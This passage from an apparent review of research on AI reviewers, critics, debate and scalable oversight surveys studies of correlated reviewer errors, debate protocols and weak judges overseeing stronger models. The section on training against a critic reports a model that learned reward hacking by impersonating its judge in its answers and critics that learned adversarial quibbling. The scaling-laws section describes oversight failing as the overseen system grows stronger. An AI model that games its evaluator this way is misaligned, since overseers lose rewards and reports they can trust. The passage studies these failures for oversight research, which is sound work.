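Measuring shared misses normally requires an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. Corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check found 30% to 78% of their shared errors. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject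 the true one, because without an answer key these look the same as cases where both models are right.

### A different kind of judge

If adding reviewers from different model families doesn't help much, adding a different type of model might. *Decision models* choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each, without writing text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models. All five judges applied the same written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already rated. They would therefore all have missed any fault that the criteria left out.

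The two kinds of judge made largely the same errors. When the decision model Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. These percentages cover only each decision model's most confident errors, so they don't measure the correlation across all verdicts. People's ratings are also an imperfect standard. On the criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings, which could happen if the people followed conventions that weren't in the criteria.

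Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated a pipeline in which the decision model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. The pipeline beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. It could make a much bigger difference to cost, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

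### One agent or several

These studies leave open whether a team should divide a review among several agents or have one agent do the whole review several times. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, compared the two on a financial task. A program wrote 300 credit assessment memos of about 1,100 words each and planted inconsistencies in most of them. Reviewers checked each memo against six requirements, for example that every mention of the applicant's income gives the same figure. Of the 1,800 checks, 664 involved a defect.

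Liu included only defects that a program could verify from the memo itself, which excluded omissions, matters of judgement and errors about outside facts. The charity's report contains such an omission, because it never mentions that the records can't be used to answer the question about vaccinations.

In the first arrangement, one agent checked all six requirements. In the second, a team of three agents running on the same model checked two requirements each. In the third, the single agent reviewed the memo three times, and Liu combined the verdicts by majority or by acting on any flag. Each cell gives the catch rate, then the false alarm rate:

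| Model | One agent | Team of three | Three reviews, majority | Three reviews, any flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 58.9% / 14.0% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 84.0% / 4.8% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 84.3% / 0.3% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 99.7% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.1% |

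With three of the four models, the team caught more defects than one agent did, and with all four it raised more false alarms. A single Sonnet agent already caught almost every defect, so the Sonnet team added only false alarms. The team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as one agent, but the average score, which weighs misses and false alarms equally, changed by two points or less.

Many of those false alarms came from dividing the work. An agent checking whether the income figures matched would flag a sentence that added a housing allowance to the income, because it had not seen that the sentence was covered by a requirement assigned to another agent. When Liu showed each agent the requirements assigned to the others, Sonnet's false alarm rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3% and Haiku's from 2.5% to 1.3%. The smaller Qwen model did not improve.

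Reviewing three times and acting on any flag caught more than the team did on every model, though it took about three times the tokens of one review. The extra reviews were far from independent. One review by Haiku missed 17.5% of the defects, so three independent reviews would all have missed about 0.5%. They missed 7.1%. (For the Qwen models, Liu used a more random setting for the repeated reviews, which makes them harder to compare with one agent.)

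All these results come from a prompt that told the agents to decide each requirement once and not return to it. Liu also ran 100 of the memos without that instruction. In those runs, dividing the work made the larger Qwen model and Sonnet worse overall and Haiku better, so a team that lets its reviewers reason freely may see a different trade-off.

Whether extra catches justify the extra false alarms depends on how common defects are. If a share *d* of the items has a defect, the divided team is worth using instead of one agent only when

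cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (rise in false alarm rate / rise in catch rate) × (1 − *d*)/*d*

Defects affected 37% of the items in the experiment, far more than a bank would normally see. At a defect rate of 2%, a miss would have to cost at least 11 times as much as a false alarm with Haiku, and 34 to 38 times as much with the Qwen models. At that rate, three reviews with a majority vote were cheapest until a miss cost roughly 15 to 55 times as much as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that point, acting on any flag was cheapest. The divided team was not the cheapest at any cost ratio Liu tried.

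## What have studies of AI critics and scalable oversight found?

More reviewers produce more flags, and research on scalable oversight is largely about how to decide which flags are right. In a typical experiment, a strong model does a task, a second strong model criticises the result, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) reads both and gives a verdict.

Researchers have to know which verdict was right to score a judge, so in nearly all of these experiments they fixed the question and the standard of correctness beforehand. The results are useful evidence about reviewing answers but weak evidence about catching errors of direction, because a critic who objected to the question itself would almost always have been wrong.

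### Why judging a criticism can be easier than finding the fault

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) sets out the premise of this work, which is that judging a piece of help must be easier than judging the whole task. The paper's example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Somebody could read a long program for an hour without noticing that it crashes on an empty list, but once a critic points this out, they can check by running it on one.

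The premise fails when the criticism is as hard to judge as the work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) pointed out that an alleged flaw can itself be flawed in a way the judge doesn't notice, and so can the objection to it. The premise also fails when the judge lacks the facts the criticism depends on.

Some direction errors are easier for a judge to check than others. A judge who has the charity's request could confirm within seconds that the charity asked about vaccinations and that the report counts bookings. The difficulty is getting a critic to raise the point. A critic might instead object that the wording of the texts doesn't matter because the clinic has no free appointments. If neither the request nor the report mentions appointments, the judge would have to call the clinic to check.

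### From summaries to code

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary gave a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a king, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

They then asked paid reviewers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some reviewers worked alone and others saw eight critiques written by the model. For one group of summaries, the writers had deliberately added a flaw that was hard to detect. These writers later checked whether the reviewers had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid.

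| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With help, reviewers' catch rate rose by two-thirds, while the share of their criticisms that were invalid hardly changed. The number of invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary by these figures, because reviewers with help made more criticisms overall.

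Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could recognise more flaws than it could explain. Its verdicts were better than its critiques for picking the best of several answers, and the gap did not close in larger models. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake with the speech-processing proposal described earlier, naming the flaw but not acting on it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a contractor had already caught. This set leaves out every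 bug that contractors overlooked, so it cannot show whether an AI critic finds bugs that people miss.

Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code and in more than 80% for planted bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although those reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also raised many more nitpicks and reported many more nonexistent bugs than they did.

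Part of this was a trade-off that McAleese and colleagues could adjust. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the planted bug, and the more likely it was to include a spurious one. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score, where

score = predicted quality + *λ* × number of passages flagged

Raising *λ* selected longer critiques, which listed more real faults but also more false ones. Training improved the critic on both measures, since CriticGPT found more planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT and invented fewer false ones.

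Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they would probably not report a bug that was missing from the draft.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down only 6% of these answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

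In both studies the critic saw the request, so it could have objected that an answer addressed the wrong question, but neither study measured how often it did. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in code. They noted that they had not investigated faults spread across many lines, which are harder to point to or explain.

Farrag's tests showed that newer models exceed these results on short programs. Larger pieces of work remain harder to review. On whole pull requests, the models Kumar tested missed most of the issues that people had raised.

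### People and AI reviewing together

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable chat assistant substantially outperformed both the assistant alone and their own unaided work.

The benefit of AI assistance is clearest when reviewers have a fixed list of things to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for reviewing court filings against debtors in cases where a court can rule without hearing from the defendant. Reviewers checked requirements such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. The tool raised their average accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time per requirement by more than 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance when the lender wrote off the debt.

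People are less reliable when their job is to catch the AI's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), three AI agents rated teaching videos, and researchers planted errors among the ratings. Experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that was not there, and 40% of the false negatives. They also changed their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

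*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several specialist agents. Across the experiments, the lead agent introduced between 45% and 61% of all errors and caught between 41% and 48%, including many of its own. The person caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents also caught local errors by the person, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

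### How debate works

A single critique leaves the judge to work out whether the critic is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to give the judge more help. The basic game has five steps:

1. Two agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each agent learns to win.

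In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. Each agent attacks the other's last point instead of listing everything that could be said about the two places, so a short exchange can settle a question whose full analysis would be too long for the judge to read.

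For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and Bob disputes her figure. Alice must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

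In theory, a judge with very limited computing power could use debate to decide any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. A weakness of the original theory was its assumption that the honest agent could carry out an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the number of steps the honest agent needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest agent can take exponentially more steps.

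Outside mathematics, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and present it as something to test.

Their rules do allow debaters to point out errors of direction. They suggest telling the judge to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing, so an agent could win the holiday debate by pointing out that the person has no leave left this year. Later experiments mostly removed this possibility by assigning each debater one of two prepared answers.

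### Who could see the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and could quote the story. A program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

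| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Guessing would score 50%. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the change. When they made the single adviser more persuasive, judges became less accurate. The researchers had also selected questions with well-settled answers, since every earlier reader with unlimited time had chosen the right answer and called it unambiguous.

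The single adviser is a weak baseline, because a judge who always believed an adviser with a randomly assigned side would be right half the time. Debate also gave the judge genuine passages from the story, which had been missing. In a review pipeline the judge can usually read the work, so experiments without hidden information are closer to normal practice.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat the single adviser on every task when the adviser was assigned a side at random. But when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, according to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,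 but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

More recent evidence also complicates the claim that lies are easy to refute. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that truth had a smaller persuasive advantage when language models argued than when people did. When listeners had little confidence in their first answer, models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. Those listeners heard only one side, so the finding is stronger evidence against relying on a single adviser than against debate.

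### When a visible answer needs a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge both the problem and the proposed answer. They also stopped forcing models to argue for answers they believed wrong. One model wrote an answer, and a critic running on the same model decided whether to agree. A weaker judge then marked the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the answer defended it without a critic.

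The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The score was the average of the judge's F1 on correct answers and its F1 on incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked: no critic | Judge checked: with critic |
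|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.)

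The critic helped in the first three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge continued to check the answer. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the judge's checking, or either from general ability.

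One critique was enough, since letting the author and critic reply to each other changed almost no verdicts. The critic helped mainly by making the judge less likely to approve wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the judge did so 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

Two details are relevant to errors of direction. On the puzzles, judges who went wrong had mostly adopted the author's way of seeing the problem. A critic helped when it proposed a different rule or showed that the author's rule did not fit. While running debates on another programming benchmark, Elasky and colleagues noticed tasks whose tests did not match their written instructions, and they used the transcripts to find and correct such tasks. In those cases the critics' arguments helped people discover that the standard was wrong, although nobody measured how often the critics would do this.

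### Human judges and AI judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues also let the judges see everything the debaters saw, but on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

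People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the difference in final accuracy between debate and the adviser could be due to chance. The result is better evidence that debate can weaken a mistaken belief than that it reliably leads people to the truth.

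AI judges that were not told what to believe started much higher and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The best oversight format may depend on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which the two advisers work through their disagreement together. The cooperative procedure did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones.

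Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss a debate before deciding. Among human judges, the accuracy of a vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and discussion did not improve individual accuracy. Among AI judges, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers had instructed some of these AI judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When all seven members of a panel were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, and a minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Qiu and Gill saw the same false consensus in a smaller experiment, but in Carro and colleagues' panels a mixture of models did help.

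### Training against a critic

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it as one on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A weaker model judged each solution, and its verdict served as the reward. This setup risks *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn a favorable verdict without being right.

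Without a critic, the author model quickly began to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and contained more approval and less checking.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer when training included a critic. The author model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

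However, when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers also tried telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious faults. The reward for defeating the author overrode this instruction, and the critic learned the same adversarial habits as when it was told to argue against every solution.

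One of those habits was to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Both the author and the critic learned this tactic, though the judge rarely accepted it. Every problem had a reference answer, so such a challenge was almost never right, and training gave the model no examples of justified challenges to learn from. Including some badly chosen questions in the training set might teach the model the difference, but that is an inference, which Kenton and colleagues did not test. They warned that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to spot in subjective work than in mathematics.

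### The gap between overseer and overseen

How far ahead can the stronger model be before oversight stops working? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. They gave each side a rating on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer is *D* points behind in a particular game, then

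chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A player rated 400 Elo points below its opponent has a 9% chance of winning. Elasky and colleagues studied oversight in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, finding a hidden backdoor in code, and a war game. They reported that overseers succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in ability, and that their success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

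Engels and colleagues also worked out when it helps to divide a large gap into steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. The answer depends on how much the task favours the overseer. These invented figures assume a total gap of 400 points and that an increase in general ability helps both sides equally:

| Steps | Task favours overseer by 300 points: each step | All steps | Task favours neither side: each step | All steps |
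|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% | 32% | 3% |

Two steps are best in the first case. In the second, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success, because each step is still more likely to fail than succeed. The rules of all four games decide who has won, so the ratings measure success at a fixed goal. If the first overseer works from a wrong account of what people want, it can still win every game and pass that error up the chain.

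### Critics that may reject the question

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, came closer to letting critics challenge the task. Eight models wrote mathematics questions for one another, one in each of 44 fields, and answered one another's questions. There was no answer key. An answer counted as correct if no critic could prove a fault in it. A critic could make three kinds of claim, each with evidence that a judge could check in a small part of the text:

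- The answer is incorrect, for example because a counterexample refutes one of its steps.
- The answer is too obscure to check, because a major step has no justification.
- The question is *ill-posed*, meaning that it is inconsistent, incomplete or ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. The critic might show two readings that lead to different results.

A panel of other models decided each claim, and people decided when the panel was not unanimous. If the claim that a question was ill-posed succeeded, the system dropped the question and neither side scored. The model that wrote a question also had to supply an answer that survived criticism from all the others.

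Judging claims seemed easier than answering. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the reference, the eight models' critiques were right 88% to 96% of the time, and their answers 16% to 99%. The ranking of the models hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the people who made the final decisions. But those people had decided only 61 claims in the main run, so replacing them was unlikely to change the ranking.

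Only one of the 61 was a claim that a question was ill-posed. The panel may have settled other such claims, and models had up to five attempts to write a valid question, which would have removed many bad ones early. Marro and colleagues did not deliberately include ill-posed questions, so their experiment does not measure how often such questions are caught.

The scoring rule also affects which models would claim that a question is ill-posed. A model loses if it cannot answer a question, but the result does not count if it shows that the question is ill-posed. It therefore has a reason to look for defects in questions it finds hard, but not in those it can answer easily. The charity's author model found its task easy, so such a rule would have given it no reason to look for defects in the task.

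Asking an ill-posed question is also a different mistake from asking the wrong question. "Did people who received a text make more bookings?" has a definite answer, and no critic could show that it is contradictory or vague. It is the wrong question only because the charity wanted to know about vaccinations. The mathematics questions had no such client, so a critic had no purpose to check them against.

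## Why do reviewers with the same criteria miss direction errors?

All three of the charity's reviewers passed a report that counted bookings instead of vaccinations. A fourth reviewer with a similar list of checks would probably have passed it too, because none of the checks covers whether bookings were the right thing to count. Shared criteria are one cause of such misses, but a pipeline can also hide a direction error from its reviewers or discard a reviewer's objection to it.

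### The limit on coverage

Suppose that 20% of the errors in a team's reports are direction errors that the criteria don't cover. Each reviewer catches 60% of the other errors, independently of the other reviewers, and the team acts on any flag. With *n* reviewers,

share of all errors caught = 0.8 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ)

One reviewer catches 48% of all errors, three catch 75% and five catch 79%. No number of reviewers can catch more than 80%.

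Chen's model of a shared blind spot uses the same formula, but here the criteria cause the blind spot, so choosing reviewers from different model families would not remove it. Across all errors, any two of these reviewers' misses correlate at 0.23, even though they are independent on the errors the reviewers look for. Real reviewers also tend to miss the same errors within their criteria, so three of them would catch less than 75%.

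Now replace one of the three with a reviewer who looks only for direction errors and catches just 30% of them. Count a missed local error as a loss of 1 and a missed direction error as a loss of 10:

| Panel | All errors caught | Local errors missed | Direction errors missed | Expected loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with the same criteria | 75% | 5.1% | 20% | 2.05 |
| Two with the same criteria, one for direction | 73% | 12.8% | 14% | 1.53 |

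(The two columns of missed errors are shares of all errors.)

The second panel catches slightly fewer errors, but the ones it misses do a quarter less harm in total. The swap reduces total harm whenever a direction error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a local one. If a direction error did ten times as much harm, the swap would help even if the new reviewer caught only 4% of direction errors.

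These losses leave out false alarms, which could be common because a reviewer can always find another question the report could have answered. Suppose a quarter of the reports are flawed, with one error each, and a false alarm is half as bad as a missed local error. The swap then reduces the total loss unless it raises the false alarm rate by more than 35 percentage points.

The 20% and 30% are assumptions. Real figures would be hard to get because, as Kimball observed, people only learn about the direction errors that someone corrects.

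### Criteria copied from the author's brief

The charity's author might have planned to compare booking rates between people who received a text and people who didn't. If the team turns this plan into a list of checks, reviewers will ask whether the booking rates are correct and whether the comparison is fair. The report can pass every check because the list contains the same mistake as the plan.

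Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, observed a similar failure in computer programs. They gave GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 written descriptions of 100 problems, such as scheduling and packing shapes into a space. In the arrangement that worked best, the model translated the description into formal requirements, and a well-tested solver searched for a solution that met them.

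Two automatic checks followed. The first tested whether the program ran on a small case and gave its answer in the right format. The second tested whether it could finish a harder case in time. If a program failed either check, the model received the error message and revised its work, for up to four rounds.

Suppose a description contains nine requirements and the model writes a program that includes only seven. The solver finds a solution that meets all seven and reports success. The program is internally consistent, so the checks find no fault and the model gets no reason to revise it. The omission is detected only when a separate reference program with all nine requirements rejects the solution.

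Wang, Song and colleagues examined 750 solutions that the reference program had rejected in this way, from the 12 problems that produced most of these rejections. They attributed 38% of the 750 to requirements the model had dropped. Revision raised the share of correct answers only from 43.5% to 47.1%, almost entirely by repairing programs that had crashed or used the wrong format.

Neither check compared the program with the written description. The experiment therefore shows that a check based on the work alone can't reveal what the work leaves out. It doesn't show that AI reviewers overlook omissions, since a reviewer who read both the program and the description might well have noticed a missing requirement. It is fairly safe to infer that a list of checks copied from an author's plan has the same limit, because the list contains nothing that the plan left out.

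### What models look for by default

A team could ask for a critical review without giving the reviewer the author's criteria. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied what models look for when prompted this way. The researchers extracted the main strengths and weaknesses from human reviews of 676 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They then had eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, review the same papers.

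Another model then labelled each point by its subject, such as the problem, the method or the experiments, and by whether it assessed impact, novelty, clarity or validity. Its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators.

When criticising papers, both people and models focused on technical soundness, but the models did so more heavily and rarely objected to a lack of novelty. Shin and colleagues measured the models' agreement with human reviewers using F1, which averaged 0.835 for weaknesses in the experiments and 0.126 for weaknesses in novelty.

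The models also paid less attention than people did to the problem a paper addresses, for example whether it is worth studying. However, this gap appeared in the strengths they listed, and models that praise well-chosen problems less often may still object to badly chosen ones just as often. The models' neglect of novelty is clearer, but an entirely unoriginal paper can still answer the right question. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about direction errors.

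All eight models had much the same bias, regardless of size, developer or ability to reason at length, so a panel drawn from several of these model families would probably have missed the same things. After Shin and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human reviews, it criticised novelty about as often as people did, but its overall agreement with the human reviewers fell from 0.348 to 0.306. It may have learned how often people raise each kind of point without learning when to raise it.

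Newer models seem to neglect novelty less. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It sorted the criticisms into 14 themes and found that both people and models often raised limited novelty. The models complained more than people did about missing comparisons with other methods and less about the cost of computation.

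None of the 14 themes was about a badly chosen problem. The closest was doubt about benchmarks, datasets and metrics, which would roughly cover an objection to counting bookings. The themes combined human and AI criticisms, so people may also rarely object to the choice of problem, at least in this field.

The improvement may come partly from the prompts. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez told the models to consider what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and why the work matters, while Shin and colleagues' prompt included none of these. The two studies also measured focus differently, which can change the result. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that reviewers used and found that models emphasised theory while people emphasised methodology.

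### Looking in the right place and raising a different objection

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms instead of broad categories. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms by people and models. The models all received the same instructions, including the journals' six criteria, and could make at most five criticisms per paper.

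When the researchers paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers, about 21% of the pairs were the same objection to the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that people had made. Three together raised 46%, compared with about 61% if their criticisms had overlapped only by chance. They did criticise 83% of the parts of the papers that people had criticised, so they often examined the right passage but objected to something else. In the same way, a reviewer might study the charity's booking figures and ask only for a margin of error.

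The limit of five criticisms probably explains some of the gap, since human reviews had no limit and contained about nine on average. The overlap between AI reviewers could come from their shared instructions or from similarities between the models. Researchers would have to give the same models different criteria to tell these causes apart.

### Reviewers who never see the request

Suppose a second charity asks whether reminders raise *bookings* and receives the same report as the first. The report is sound for that charity. A reviewer that sees neither request can't tell the two cases apart and will flag them equally often. Its catch rate on such pairs equals its false alarm rate, so d′ is zero however capable the model is.

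It is hard to say how many direction errors a pipeline misses because its reviewer has the same criteria as the writer, since a report often contains clues to its purpose. A reviewer might guess that a charity sending vaccination reminders cares about vaccinations. It would be less likely to question a report that opened by describing its aim as measuring bookings.

Giving reviewers a paraphrase of the request can be as bad as not giving them the request at all. If the author summarises the task as "assess the effect of reminders on bookings", the report will match that summary even if the original request asked for something else. Qiu and Gill avoided this risk by giving their reviewer the original request word for word.

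### Accepting the premise

Even seeing the exact request doesn't help a reviewer who accepts a false premise in it. The charity that wanted to compare two wordings assumed that the wording kept people away, but the clinic had no free appointments. A reviewer who shares that assumption will check only whether the comparison was fair.

Tests of false premises have had very uneven results. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model was not too cautious in general, since it refused only 0.7% of 150 questions that did have an answer.

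Three comparable models did far better. Gemma made up answers to about 26% of the false-premise questions, Llama to 13% and Ministral to 7%. None of the four is a leading model, and the differences between them are too large to predict one model's result from another's.

A model may also detect that something is wrong without identifying what. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests how models handle flawed requests for recommendations, scores detection and diagnosis separately. The detection rate is the share of flawed requests in which the model detects a problem. For each detected problem, the model gets 2 points for identifying the root cause, 1 for a related but incomplete diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one.

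Suppose a model detects a problem in six out of ten flawed requests. It identifies the cause in three, comes close in two and misdiagnoses one. Its detection rate is 60% and its diagnosis score is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The diagnosis score excludes the flaws the model missed, so a model that rarely detects anything could still score very well on diagnosis. In the charity's case, "the data may not fully support the conclusion" would probably earn 1 point, and "the request was about vaccinations, but the records count bookings" would earn 2.

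Both tests put the false premise in a request that the model had to answer. A reviewer also sees finished work that treats the premise as true, which may make the premise more convincing. This is an inference, but Elasky and colleagues saw something similar when judges adopted the author's way of looking at a puzzle.

A reviewer can also make the author's mistake independently. Wang, Song and colleagues attributed 16% of the failures they examined to models that recognised a familiar type of problem and solved that instead of the one they were given. This error is very close to Kimball's right answer to the wrong problem. In the travelling purchaser problem, for instance, a buyer may skip cities where there is nothing to buy, but GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour of every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem.

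On five of the 12 problems, all three models wrote programs that produced rejected solutions. Those five problems accounted for about 60% of the failures examined. Wang, Song and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the cause was how the problems were described, not one model's weaknesses. If so, a reviewer from another developer could misread the description in the same way as the model that wrote the program, and conclude that the program was correct. They did not use the models as reviewers, so this claim about reviewers is also an inference.

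### Work split into parts

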